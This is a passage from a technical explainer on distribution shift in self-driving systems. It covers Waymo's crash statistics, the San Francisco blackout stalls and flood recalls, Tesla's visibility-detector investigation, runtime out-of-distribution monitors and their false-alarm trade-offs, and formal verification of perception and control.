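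Another criticism is that the average human driver is a low standard, because the average includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo answers that it wants to measure its effect on roads as they are. It also cites insurance data for 25 million miles, in which its cars had 90% fewer bodily-injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The insurance comparison addresses the age of the cars well, but it does not separate out drunk drivers.

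Waymo's cars also often drive empty, so there are fewer people who could be injured in a crash. Waymo points out that airbags open whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes in which an airbag opened fell by the same 82%.

The objection most relevant to distribution shift is that Waymo combines all its software versions. Waymo replies that splitting the miles would weaken the statistics, and that recent miles dominate the total because the fleet has grown. Successive editions of the page allow a partial check. Waymo's figures through March 2026 cover 220.6 million miles and imply 156 injury crashes. The next 50.7 million miles therefore added 27, or 0.53 per million miles, compared with 0.71 before. Late reports and changes in method can change the counts, and the difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that newer versions are worse.

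### A dangerous condition inside a good total

Suppose two of Waymo's three serious crashes had happened in a rare condition that made up 0.1% of its miles. That is about 271,000 miles, so the rate in that condition would be 7.4 serious crashes per million miles, or 35 times the human average of 0.21. The published total would be the same. If the fleet then moved to a city where the condition made up 10% of miles, its overall rate would be about 0.74 per million, or 3.5 times the human average.

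Even if none of the three crashes had happened in that condition, the zero-failure bound for 271,000 miles would be 11 serious crashes per million miles. So a record this large can rule out a high average rate without ruling out a high rate in a condition that the cars seldom met. With a heavy tail of rare conditions, there may be many such gaps.

### New cities, freeways and winter

Waymo's injury-crash rate varies fairly little between its five cities, from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. The benchmark rate for human drivers varies much more, from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. So the record is reasonable evidence that Waymo would have a similar injury rate in another warm US city with similar streets. It is weaker evidence for any particular percentage reduction from the human rate. That reduction ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco,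 mostly because human crash rates differ.

Driving in a new city can produce useful evidence about that city fairly quickly. Two injury crashes in the first two million miles would put the upper bound on the injury-crash rate at about 3.1 per million miles, below the average benchmark of 3.77. Showing that the serious-injury rate is also below its benchmark would take about 14 million miles without a serious injury.

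The published comparison excludes freeways, where Waymo says it has driven only limited miles. Results from city streets are also a poor guide to freeway safety. Collisions at intersections account for 389 of the 841 injury crashes that Waymo's cars avoided, and freeways have no ordinary intersections. In rear-end collisions, which do occur on freeways, the reduction was only 48%. Hazards such as freeway construction zones require separate evidence.

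The record contains no evidence about driving in snow. Waymo says that none of its current cities has appreciable snowfall, so neither its own miles nor the human benchmark includes it. Another 271 million miles in the same cities would not fill that gap.

### The San Francisco power outage

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but sometimes requested confirmation from a remote worker that it was safe to go. So many cars did this at once that the requests backed up, and cars stood in traffic waiting for an answer.

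The filing *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars in the affected area made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes. In 96% of cases the car eventually drove on without anyone having to fetch it. One stopped car contributed to a 40-minute delay for an ambulance, and another blocked a fire crew. An emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a call to Waymo's hotline for first responders, mostly on hold. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo spoke at a regulatory conference of a "small number of instances" in which its cars obstructed emergency vehicles. The city calls its own records a significant undercount and objects that Waymo keeps the times and places of the stops confidential.

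These delays do not count as crashes, so they do not affect Waymo's safety record. The delays also show why the number of cars or crossings is a poor measure of the evidence. Suppose each car has a one-in-1,000 chance of being stuck at any given moment. If the 829 cars were independent, the chance of ten or more being stuck at once would be about one in 50 million. But the cars shared the same outage, the same cautious software and the same remote staff, so what made one car stop also made others stop.

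The problem was worse because the cars shared a remote staff. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars. Suppose all 70 are on duty and each request takes a minute. They could handle 700 requests spread evenly over an hour without delay, but if all 700 arrived at once, the last ones would take ten minutes to resolve. One car could pass thousands of tests at a dark signal without revealing this delay, because it arises only when many cars ask for help at once. Waymo says its procedure had worked in smaller outages. Fleet size is therefore part of the operating conditions, and adding cars can cause a distribution shift even when the streets stay the same.

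The same problem affects what engineers can learn from the 7,000 crossings. Suppose each had gone perfectly. As independent trials, they would put the failure rate at dark signals below 3/7,000, or 0.04%. For n trials from a single event, with a correlation ρ between any two of them, the equivalent number of independent trials is roughly:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If ρ is just 0.01, the 7,000 crossings are equivalent to about 99 independent ones, and the bound rises to 3%. Engineers cannot measure ρ from one outage, because that requires comparing several. The 20 December outage was one trial of how the fleet copes with a citywide power cut, and the fleet did badly.

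Some stuck robotaxis were blocking others. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a company that treats each car as independent may have difficulty clearing them. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out mobile networks. In an earthquake, the cars might therefore lose contact with remote staff just when most of them need help.

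Waymo has since given its cars information about regional outages so that they cross dark signals more decisively. This update may well reduce the number of requests, but it also means that the 7,000 crossings are evidence about an older version. Waymo also says it can bring in more staff during major incidents, but at a city hearing in March 2026 it could not say how many people it had added. SFMTA wants regulators to require companies to have emergency plans that grow with their fleets and to test those plans in exercises. A useful exercise would be to replay the requests from that evening, scaled up to the planned fleet, and measure how long each car waits with the staff actually on duty.

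## Detecting unfamiliar inputs while driving

No test programme covers every condition a fleet will meet, so developers add runtime monitors, which check during the drive whether the car can rely on an ML component for the current input. A monitor scores each input and, if the score exceeds a threshold, starts a fallback such as slowing down or alerting a driver. For example, if a camera frame scores 0.83 against a threshold of 0.70, the car might slow until the scores drop again.

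Safety monitors are older than machine learning. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin et al., 2024) describes one for an industrial robot that must not hit people. It compares the robot's braking distance with the laser-measured distance to the nearest obstacle, and it doesn't have to identify the obstacle. A car with the same rule would brake hard for everything around it, including vehicles moving with the traffic. To react differently to pedestrians and vehicles, the monitor would need the output of the network it is supposed to check. Engineers therefore rely on indirect signs that the network may be wrong.

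### The main scores

Some scores use only the network's output. A classifier calculates a raw score z for each class, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities that add up to 1. The simplest monitor raises an alarm when the highest probability is low. Another uses the energy, which is high when all the raw scores are low:

softmax confidence = exp(highest z) / Σ exp(z)

energy = −ln Σ exp(z)

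Suppose the raw scores for pedestrian, cyclist and car are 12, 4 and 3 for a clearly visible pedestrian, and 5, −3 and −4 for a heap of rubbish bags. Softmax depends only on the differences between the scores, so it gives pedestrian a probability of 99.95% in both cases. The energy is −12 for the pedestrian and −5 for the bags, so a threshold of −8 would separate them. Energy fails when an unfamiliar object produces a high raw score, which ordinary training does nothing to prevent.

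Other scores measure how far the network's internal features h are from those of the training data. The Mahalanobis distance compares h with the mean μ of each class and takes the smallest result, with Σ as the covariance matrix of the features:

distance = √[(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)]

If the features are uncorrelated, a deviation of 5 counts as five standard deviations in a feature with a standard deviation of 1, but as half a standard deviation in a feature with a standard deviation of 10. The method assumes that each class forms a single cloud, but pedestrians by day and by night may form two, with the mean in an empty region between them. The nearest-neighbour distance avoids this assumption by measuring how far h is from, say, the tenth-closest training example, but the car then has to store and search a large set of examples. Neither method can detect an object that does not affect the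 features.

An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately for the same task. Their disagreement can distinguish an ambiguous input from an unfamiliar one. Suppose five networks each give a figure a 60% chance of being a pedestrian and 40% of being a cyclist. The image is probably just unclear. If three networks are certain of a pedestrian and two of a cyclist, the average is again 60% to 40%, but the training data evidently did not settle the answer. Engineers can measure the difference with entropy, which is 0 bits for a certain answer and 0.97 bits for 60% to 40%:

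disagreement = entropy of the average answer − average entropy of the answers

This gives 0 bits in the first case and 0.97 in the second. Five networks need about five times the computation of one. Disagreement among the networks gave useful warning of crashes in the CARNOVEL simulations, but in the *Shifts* dataset the uncertainty of a similar group of networks hardly differed between Moscow and unfamiliar cities.

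Another score is an autoencoder's reconstruction error, which led SMIRK to reject the construction worker as an anomaly. An autoencoder that compresses too little can also reproduce objects that were not in its training data, so the system may wrongly accept them as familiar.

Prediction networks allow a further score, because the road soon supplies the right answer. The monitor can take the last few seconds of observed motion, have the network forecast the later part from the earlier part, and compare the forecast with what happened. It then calculates the gradient of the loss, which indicates how strongly the network's parameters would have to change to fit this scene. For a final layer with parameters w, features h and a true position y, the squared error and the length of its gradient are:

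loss = (wᵀh − y)²

gradient score = 2 × |wᵀh − y| × ‖h‖

The score therefore rises with the forecast error and with the strength of the features. It can reveal an unusual manoeuvre only after it has begun. For example, a car about to reverse out of a one-way street still looks like an ordinary parked car.

### AUROC and the false-alarm rate at 95% detection

Researchers usually compare scores using two figures that do not depend on the threshold. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. The 52% for new cities in *Shifts* is an AUROC.

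To calculate the false-alarm rate at 95% detection, or FPR95, engineers lower the threshold until the monitor flags 95% of unfamiliar inputs, then measure the share of familiar inputs it also flags. Some papers on image classification instead set the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, and report the share of unfamiliar inputs that also pass. The reported figure is then a miss rate, and the false-alarm rate is fixed at 5%. A reviewer should check which version a developer used.

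### Street-scene benchmarks

The benchmark *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) tests whether a monitor can find the pixels of unfamiliar objects in street images. One part, RoadAnomaly21, has unfamiliar objects anywhere in the image, and the other, RoadObstacle21, has obstacles on the road ahead.

| False-alarm rate at 95% detection, per pixel | RoadAnomaly21 | RoadObstacle21 |
|---|---|---|
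| Ensemble | 91.1% | 77.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 87.0% | 13.1% |
| Softmax confidence | 72.1% | 16.6% |
| Image resynthesis, a form of reconstruction | 25.9% | 4.7% |
| Maximized entropy, trained with extra images of unfamiliar objects | 15.0% | 0.8% |

The simplest scores did badly, and the ensemble did worst although it needed the most computation. By 2024, the strongest methods had reduced the rate on RoadAnomaly21 to a few per cent. Like maximized entropy, they used training images of objects outside the driving classes. This clearly helps, but the training then covers some of the kinds of object that the monitor is meant to detect as unfamiliar, so an engineer should test it on objects that differ from those in the extra images.

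Even a 1% false-positive rate is high for pixels, because it amounts to 20,000 falsely flagged pixels in an image of two million, far more than a distant pedestrian covers. Software can filter them out if they are scattered, but the car may brake for a patch of them. Every image in RoadAnomaly21 contains an anomaly, so the benchmark cannot be used to measure how often a monitor would raise an alarm on an ordinary commute.

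Covariate shift is harder for monitors to detect than strange objects are, because the whole image changes and nothing stands out. The results in driving have been poor. Glare left one vision-language model's confidence far above its accuracy, and SafeML's thresholds for traffic signs did not transfer to fog and frost. A harmless change can also produce false alarms. Suppose familiar frames have normally distributed scores and the threshold passes 95% of them. If wet roads raise every score by one standard deviation, the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 26%, even if the network drives just as well in the wet.

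### Why most alarms are false

Suppose one frame in 10,000 contains something unfamiliar, and the monitor flags 95% of such frames and 5% of ordinary ones. In 10,000 frames, engineers should expect:

real alarms: 1 × 0.95 = 0.95

false alarms: 9,999 × 0.05 ≈ 500

share of alarms that are real: 0.95 / (0.95 + 500) ≈ 0.2%

At ten frames per second, 10,000 frames take about 17 minutes, and the monitor raises a false alarm every two seconds on average. The AUROC does not show this problem, since it is 99% for this monitor if the scores of familiar and unfamiliar frames follow two normal curves of equal width.

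Engineers can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the monitor then misses more unfamiliar frames. With the same two curves, a threshold at which half of the alarms are real would detect only about 21% of the unfamiliar frames. To still detect 95% of them with half of the alarms real, the monitor would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 10,500 and an AUROC above 99.99%.

An alarm that is real only 0.2% of the time can still be worth acting on if the reaction prevents more than about 500 times as much harm in a real case as it causes in a false alarm. Easing off the accelerator for a moment may meet this condition, but stopping on a motorway almost certainly does not. Developers can therefore set a low threshold for a mild reaction and a higher one for a drastic reaction. Even with a mild reaction, the monitor in the example would leave the car hardly usable, because the car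 would ease off every two seconds.

The estimate that one frame in 10,000 is unfamiliar matters as much as the monitor's figures. Test sets usually contain a far larger share of unfamiliar inputs, often half, than the road does. On a set that is half unfamiliar, 95% of the same monitor's alarms would be real. Engineers should ask for the number of false alarms per hour on ordinary recorded drives, which can be measured without assuming how rare unfamiliar inputs are.

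### Using sequences of frames

A real object stays in view for many frames, so a monitor can wait for several alarms in a row. If errors in different frames were independent, three false alarms in a row would occur with probability 0.05³, or about one in 8,000. The monitor would still detect 0.95³, or about 86%, of unfamiliar objects that stay in view for three frames. The share of alarms that are real would rise from 0.2% to about 41%.

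However, successive frames are far from independent. If each false alarm has an 80% chance of recurring in the next frame, the probability of three in a row is 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 3.2%, and only about 0.3% of alarms are real. Engineers can measure the chance of recurrence on ordinary drives before deciding how many frames to require.

For a lasting condition such as fog, a running total makes better use of weak evidence. One common form, the cumulative sum, adds each frame's score s, subtracts an allowance k and never goes below zero:

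new total = max(0, old total + s − k)

Suppose scores average 0 in clear weather and 1 in fog, k (the amount subtracted from each score before it is added to the total) is 0.5, and the alarm sounds when the total reaches 5. In fog, the total grows by an average of 0.5 per frame and reaches 5 after about ten frames, or one second. In clear weather, it keeps falling back to zero. A single odd frame with a score of 3 adds only 2.5, and the total soon falls again. Because the alarm depends on scores adding up over several frames, the method is unsuitable for detecting a ladder that comes into view half a second before the car reaches it.

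The longer a monitor waits to raise an alarm, the less distance the car has left to stop. Suppose an object is in view for 30 frames, and one monitor flags the first 15 while another flags the last 15. Their detection rates per frame are equal, but the second may raise the alarm too late for the car to stop. A useful test therefore measures detection per encounter instead of per frame, and counts an alarm as a detection only if it comes early enough for the car's fallback maneuver to work.

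### Unfamiliar inputs or wrong outputs

Much of the research on monitoring neural networks is about flagging inputs that differ from the training data. Ferreira and colleagues object that it is unclear what counts as different, that some unfamiliar inputs are harmless, and that networks also make mistakes on familiar ones. They want to judge a monitor by how well it detects the network's wrong predictions.

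An invented log of 100,000 frames shows how much the choice matters:

| | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar frames | 98,300 | 700 |
| Unfamiliar frames | 700 | 300 |

A perfect detector of unfamiliar frames would flag the 1,000 frames in the second row and have an AUROC of 100%. But it would catch only 300 of the 1,000 errors, and 700 of its 1,000 alarms would interrupt the network when it was right.

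There is a good argument for detecting unfamiliar inputs as a substitute for detecting errors. A network with a fixed list of classes is always wrong about an object of a new kind, such as a dog if the network was trained on Cityscapes. Detecting unfamiliarity also requires no examples of failure. Engineers need such examples to train or tune an error detector, but have them only for conditions they already know. An error detector is itself a learned function with its own training distribution, so it may fail on the same new inputs as the network it monitors.

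These arguments support building a monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs, but for safety it should be graded on how often the network makes a dangerous error without a timely alarm and how often the alarm goes off unnecessarily. Errors need to be separated by danger because calling a parked van a car has no consequences, while losing a pedestrian in the car's path for a second can be fatal. Engineers should also report the results separately for each kind of cause, as Ferreira and colleagues recommend, because a monitor that catches most errors in fog may catch none of those caused by a deliberately altered road marking.

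### Choosing a fallback

The right reaction depends on why the network is unreliable. If a camera has failed, a second sensor may replace it, and software can sometimes clean up mild image noise. According to Ferreira and colleagues, neither remedy helps with a familiar kind of object in an unusual form, such as an overturned truck, because the sensors are working and the image is clear. If the system detects an entirely new kind of object, it should not count on classifying it better later, but it can still treat the object as something to avoid if another component measures its position. A monitor that outputs only "unfamiliar" does not give the planner enough information to choose among these reactions.

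A fallback also carries risks of its own, such as a rear-end collision when the car brakes for no visible reason. A simple model adds the two:

remaining risk per mile = e × (1 − d × s) + a × h

Here e is the rate of dangerous errors, d is the share that the monitor detects in time, s is the share of those detected errors in which the fallback prevents harm, a is the rate of false alarms, and h is the chance that a false alarm causes a crash. If e is 10 per 100,000 miles, the monitor and fallback reduce the first term from 10 to 1.9 when d and s are both 90%. Almost a fifth of that risk remains even at these high rates.

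The false alarms in the earlier example came once every two seconds, which at 50 km/h is about 58 per mile. If each made the car brake, with only a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a crash, the second term would be about 58 crashes per 100,000 miles, almost six times the danger the monitor was meant to reduce. With one false alarm per 100 miles, the second term would be negligible.

A driver assistance system relies on the driver to take over when it fails. If a driver needs three seconds to look up, understand the situation and brake, a car at 100 km/h covers 83 metres before it starts to slow. An alert one second before a collision would come too late to help, even though it would count as a success if the detector were scored on the number of frames it flags.

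### Tesla's degradation detector

Timing is central to a US investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver assistance system that relies only on cameras. When Tesla began dropping radar from its cars in mid-2021, it introduced software that is supposed to recognise when poor visibility degrades the cameras' performance. NHTSA opened the investigation in October 2024 after four crashes in reduced visibility. It has now identified nine such crashes, one of them fatal.

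NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes of this kind, and in each of those FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla began work on an update to the detector in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

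Glare, fog and dust are common, and Tesla's large fleet has almost certainly recorded them many times. A monitor that detected only unfamiliar images could therefore give no warning when these conditions hid the car ahead from the cameras. This detector needs to determine whether FSD can still perceive the road well enough, which is the error-based target.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, EA26002, the stage at which it examines a suspected defect in depth and may then seek a recall. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) puts the number of cars at about 3.2 million and describes the analysis as still under way in October. News coverage up to early December mentions neither a closure nor a recall, so the defect remains an allegation.

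The nine crashes cannot show how often the detector fails, because NHTSA selected only drives that ended in a crash. The sample omits every drive in which the detector warned the driver in time, and probably some in which it failed. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting.

The regulator's next letter asks for much of what is missing. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), dated 2 July, it asks Tesla for:

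- the conditions that the detector cannot recognise
- the time from when an obstruction such as fog comes into view until the system recognises it, and until it alerts the driver
- the threshold for each alert, and the counts of correct alarms, false alarms, misses and correct silences
- the number of examples with fog, glare or dust in the training, validation and test data
- every change meant to reduce false alarms and false braking, and any effect on missed detections

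The last item concerns the trade-off in the base-rate calculation. A company whose customers complain about needless braking has a strong reason to raise the threshold, but this causes misses, which are much harder to notice than needless braking. The counts will also need careful interpretation, because if Tesla's test set contains a lot of fog and glare, the share of alarms that are correct will be far higher there than on the road.

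NHTSA also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. A quieter alert makes false alarms less annoying, but drivers can miss real warnings more easily. Neither change affects the detector's AUROC, but both may affect whether a driver brakes. Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to reply.

### Waymo's flood recall

In Waymo's case, a car reacted wrongly to a hazard it had detected. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio approached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross and slowed down, but still drove in. WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026) reports that floodwater from Salado Creek swept the car away and that crews recovered it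 four days later. Another empty Waymo car had needed rescuing from high water in the same city on 4 April.

Engineers who tested only the water detector would count 20 April as a success. Slowing down is a sensible reaction to a puddle, and a car that stopped for every puddle would block traffic whenever it rained. But the car has to react more strongly as the possible harm grows. If driving into deep water is 10,000 times as bad as stopping unnecessarily, the car should stop as soon as the chance of deep water exceeds about one in 10,000. Engineers would have to estimate that chance from images of the surface, which give little direct evidence of depth.

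Waymo recalled the driving system in all 3,791 affected cars. On the day of the incident, it applied an interim remedy that used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a raised risk of flooding. This narrows the ODD but does not change how a car reacts to water. The company decides in advance which roads to avoid, so that the car does not have to decide when it reaches the water. This was probably the quickest way to reduce the risk, but it works only if the company learns of the flood risk before a car reaches the water. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report, and NHTSA told the company to file an amended report describing that remedy.

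Advance warning soon proved inadequate during a storm in Atlanta. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car* reports that on 20 May an empty Waymo car got stuck in floodwater before the National Weather Service had issued any flood alert and before Waymo's other triggers had taken effect. Waymo said that only this car had to be recovered and that a handful of others were delayed.

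A journalist was riding in one of the other cars. AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) reports that the car got stuck three times and that remote staff twice had to reverse it out. Once it entered a flooded road at normal speed, which suggests that it had not recognised the water at all. Another time it chose the lane with deeper water, although cars in the next lane were getting through. One passenger's account is limited evidence, but it points to a detection failure as well as the weak reaction that Waymo described in its recall report. Waymo did not answer when AJC asked how a car would respond to a flood not caused by weather, such as one from a burst water main, which a control based on weather data could not anticipate.

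On 18 November, Waymo paused its service in San Francisco during a storm. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reports that several cars had already caused traffic jams because they could not get through flooded streets. Engineers can test this kind of control against past storms by replaying the weather data in the order it arrived and comparing when the control would have closed each road with when the road flooded. They can then count the cars on each road between those two times, which would have had to rely on their own detection and reaction.

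## Formal proofs and statistical guarantees under shift

Tests and monitors do not show how a network behaves on untried inputs. A formal proof can cover every input in a defined set, however rare, so it still holds if the frequencies of inputs within the set change. A statistical guarantee is weaker because it only limits how often an error exceeds some bound, and it depends on those frequencies. Both rely on an assumption that links the mathematics to real driving, and distribution shift can break that assumption.

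### Proving a property of a network

Network verification starts from an input set and a property that the output should have for every input in the set. Suppose a tiny network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and a positive output y means "pedestrian":

a = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 0.5)

b = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

y = a − b

If both inputs lie between 0.4 and 0.6, then a is at least 0.3 and b is at most 0.2, so y is at least 0.1. This proves that the answer is "pedestrian" for infinitely many inputs.

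If the inputs range from 0.3 to 0.7, a is at least 0.1 and b at most 0.4, so the same method gives only y ≥ −0.3. The property still holds, but this bound is too loose to prove it because the method combines the lowest a with the highest b, and no input produces both. A verifier can prove the property by splitting the problem into two cases. If x₁ ≤ x₂, b is zero and y is at least 0.1. If x₁ > x₂, y equals 2x₂ − 0.5, which is also at least 0.1. However, each additional unit of this kind can double the number of cases.

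Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the leading tools combine bounds and case splitting in this way. Three of them settled all 186 properties of a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with five inputs and 300 units. A learned speed controller that receives only a few numbers, such as speed and distance, could be equally small, and engineers could verify it over the whole range of those inputs in its ODD.

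Networks that classify images are harder to verify. One of the competition's networks classifies 83.5% of small photographs correctly, but the strongest tool proved that the answer stays the same under tiny pixel changes for only 66.0% and ran out of time on another 6.6%. The verifiers also contain bugs. The fourth-placed tool gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one such answer. Engineers should therefore confirm an important proof with a second tool.

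### Why small pixel changes do not describe fog

For images, the usual input set contains every version of one labelled picture in which no pixel changes by more than ε. This suits sensor noise and some deliberate attacks, but not fog. As calculated earlier, fog with a visibility of 100 metres leaves about 9% of the contrast at 80 metres. A dark coat with a pixel value of 50, seen through fog with a value of 200, then appears as 0.09 × 50 + 0.91 × 200, or about 187. The pixel has changed by 137 on a scale of 0 to 255.

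Engineers cannot simply set ε to 137. No pixel value is more than 128 away from mid-grey, so the set around every picture would include the same uniformly grey image. A network cannot label that image both "pedestrian" and "empty road", so the property would be false for a picture of a pedestrian, a picture of an empty road, or both. The set has to include foggy versions of the scene without including everything else that is equally far away in pixel values.

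Images from a new city differ from the old ones by more than a small change. The competition includes networks that recognise German traffic signs, with properties that allow pixel values to change by up to 15 around a few German test images. The most accurate of these networks scores 96.5% on German signs, but 88.2% on Belgian signs and 81.5% on Chinese signs, counting only the classes that the countries share. Proofs about small changes to the German images would not have revealed this drop.

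### Learned perturbation sets

Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, replace the pixel limit with a generative model. They train the model on pairs of original and altered images, so that it can produce altered versions of a new image x. A short list of numbers, z, controls the alteration. The input set is everything that the generator G can produce with z inside a given radius:

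S(x) = { G(x, μ(x) + zσ(x)) : ‖z‖ ≤ δ }

Here μ(x) is the typical alteration for that image and σ(x) is the spread of the alterations, both of which the model also learns. The verifier treats the generator and the classifier as one long network with z as its input, and tries to prove that the label never changes. The table shows how many of 100 correctly classified images the verifier could certify within 20 minutes each.

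| Alteration | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, small photographs | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| Fog, small photographs | 84 | 64 | 11 |
| Shear (slanting), handwritten digits | 76 | 4 | 0 |

An image may go uncertified because a counterexample exists or because the verifier ran out of time. A counterexample is useful because an engineer can look at it and judge whether the classifier failed or the generator produced an unrealistic image.

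Certification can also reveal differences that accuracy doesn't show. Two training methods had similar accuracy on sheared digits (78.7% and 79.5%), but at δ = 0.1 the verifier certified 37.0% of images for the first and 73.8% for the second. A third method, which used the shear model during training, reached 86.6%, so developers benefit from knowing which shift to expect.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate is only as reliable as the generator, that their method handles only small networks, and that collecting data for each new shift can be expensive. Their fog is artificial, since they trained the generator on images altered by a standard corruption program. In the ACDC comparison, scores in artificial fog predicted scores in real fog poorly. The radius δ has no physical unit, and its effect varies from image to image, so nobody can convert δ = 0.2 into metres of visibility.

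The field has not yet reached the scale of driving. In 2026 the competition's benchmark for real-world shifts still consisted of images of sheared digits. The competition's object detector took images of 52 × 52 pixels, and its camera-movement benchmark covered displacements of about a hundredth of a millimetre.

A wrong model of the environment can also invalidate a proof about a whole vehicle. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Robey and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier work on a one-tenth-scale racing car with lidar. Researchers had proved its learned controllers safe on a simulated track, but on a real track the car crashed several times. Metal surfaces had deflected the lidar beams, so parts of the wall looked like openings. Covering those surfaces greatly reduced the number of crashes.

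Waite and colleagues then added sensor noise to the environment model. A generator can learn blur or contrast changes because they vary smoothly as the car moves. But reflections appear and disappear abruptly, so the team trained a classifier to predict which beams would be lost and set those beams to the maximum range. With this noise model and a network that cleans up the scans, they proved the car could drive the track safely. To keep the proof manageable, they used 21 of the scanner's 1,081 beams and a track without other vehicles.

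### Perception contracts

A controller can be safe with imperfect perception if engineers know how large the errors can be. A perception contract M gives the acceptable perception outputs for each true state x, such as a distance and speed. Two conditions must hold throughout a region R of safe states:

- **Conformance:** in every environment covered, the perception output at x lies in M(x).
- **Correctness:** whichever of those outputs the controller receives, its action keeps the car in R.

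A car that starts in R is therefore still in R after one step and, by the same argument, after every later step. Engineers can prove correctness from the vehicle dynamics and the controller, but they have to test conformance on data because it also depends on the camera, the network and the weather.

Suppose a car needs 32 metres to stop and brakes when the estimated distance to a stationary vehicle falls to 40 metres. If the error stays within the contract's limit of 5 metres, the car starts braking at a true distance of at least 35 metres and stops in time. If fog causes an overestimate of 12 metres, it starts braking at 28 metres and hits the vehicle. The proof is still correct, but it assumes an error of at most 5 metres.

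*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) uses such a contract while the car is driving. The true state is then unknown, so the method works backwards from the perception output to all the states that could have produced it, and the controller acts on the riskiest of these. If an estimate of 40 metres could come from any true distance between 35 and 45 metres, the controller acts as if the distance were 35.

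This requires any action that is safe in the riskiest state to be safe in the others too. That is plausible for braking but less so for steering, where a correction for a car too far to the right could push a car already on the left side of its lane out of the lane. Miao and colleagues chose the weights in their risk measure by trial and error.

They tested the method in the CARLA simulator, on a car that uses learned vehicle and lane detectors to follow another car. Three road shapes, six weather settings and three controllers gave 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, all 54 were safe. With the learned detectors, the nine scenarios in clear weather were safe and the 45 in fog and rain were not. (The researchers had searched for weather that caused failures, so these figures do not estimate a failure rate.) The correction made 33 of the 45 safe and increased the driving time in those by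 an average of 2.8%.

Miao and colleagues traced the other 12 failures to broken conformance. They had learned the set of possible states from about 5,000 examples instead of proving that it always contained the true state, and on unseen data it did so 91.2% of the time. If frames were independent, only about one in 10,000 drives of 100 frames would conform throughout. The theorem therefore probably does not explain most of the 33 successes.

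The three controllers completed 6, 12 and 15 of their 15 bad-weather scenarios, although they used the same detectors and learned set. A likely reason is that each controller steers the car into different positions, and conformance fails in some of them. Engineers should therefore retest conformance after changing the controller, even if perception stays the same.

### Safety filters with a growing margin

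A safety filter changes a planner's command only when the command would be dangerous. One common type uses a control barrier function, h, which is positive in safe states and zero at the limit. The filter restricts how fast h may fall, and the restriction tightens as h approaches zero. If h is the distance to an obstacle beyond the minimum gap, a simple rule with a margin ε for perception error is:

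permitted approach speed = κ × (h − ε)

With κ = 0.5 per second and h = 10 metres, the car may approach at 5 m/s if perception is perfect, and at 3 m/s with a margin of 4 metres. A fixed margin can be too small for unfamiliar inputs. *ATOM-CBF* (Yun and Azizan, 2025) instead sets the margin by multiplying an uncertainty score by the largest ratio of error to uncertainty in the calibration data. If that ratio is 2 metres per unit, a score of 0.5 gives a margin of 1 metre and a score of 3 gives 6 metres.

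A simulated small car learned to locate small round obstacles with lidar and was then tested on larger squares, triangles and stars. One version of the filter used disagreement between five networks as its score. The other used SCOD, which measures how unusual an input is for a single network.

| 1,000 runs each | No margin | Margin from SCOD | Margin from five networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 63.6% | 96.1% | 33.7% |
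| Got stuck | 18.4% | 3.9% | 66.3% |
| Collided | 18.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Time steps with the distance error inside its calculated range | – | 20.6% | 70.3% |

The five networks were slightly better at telling familiar from unfamiliar inputs, but they made the car almost unusable because their scores rose too much for the new shapes. A detection metric such as AUROC does not measure this effect. The comparison also lacks a filter with a generous fixed margin, which might have avoided the collisions too.

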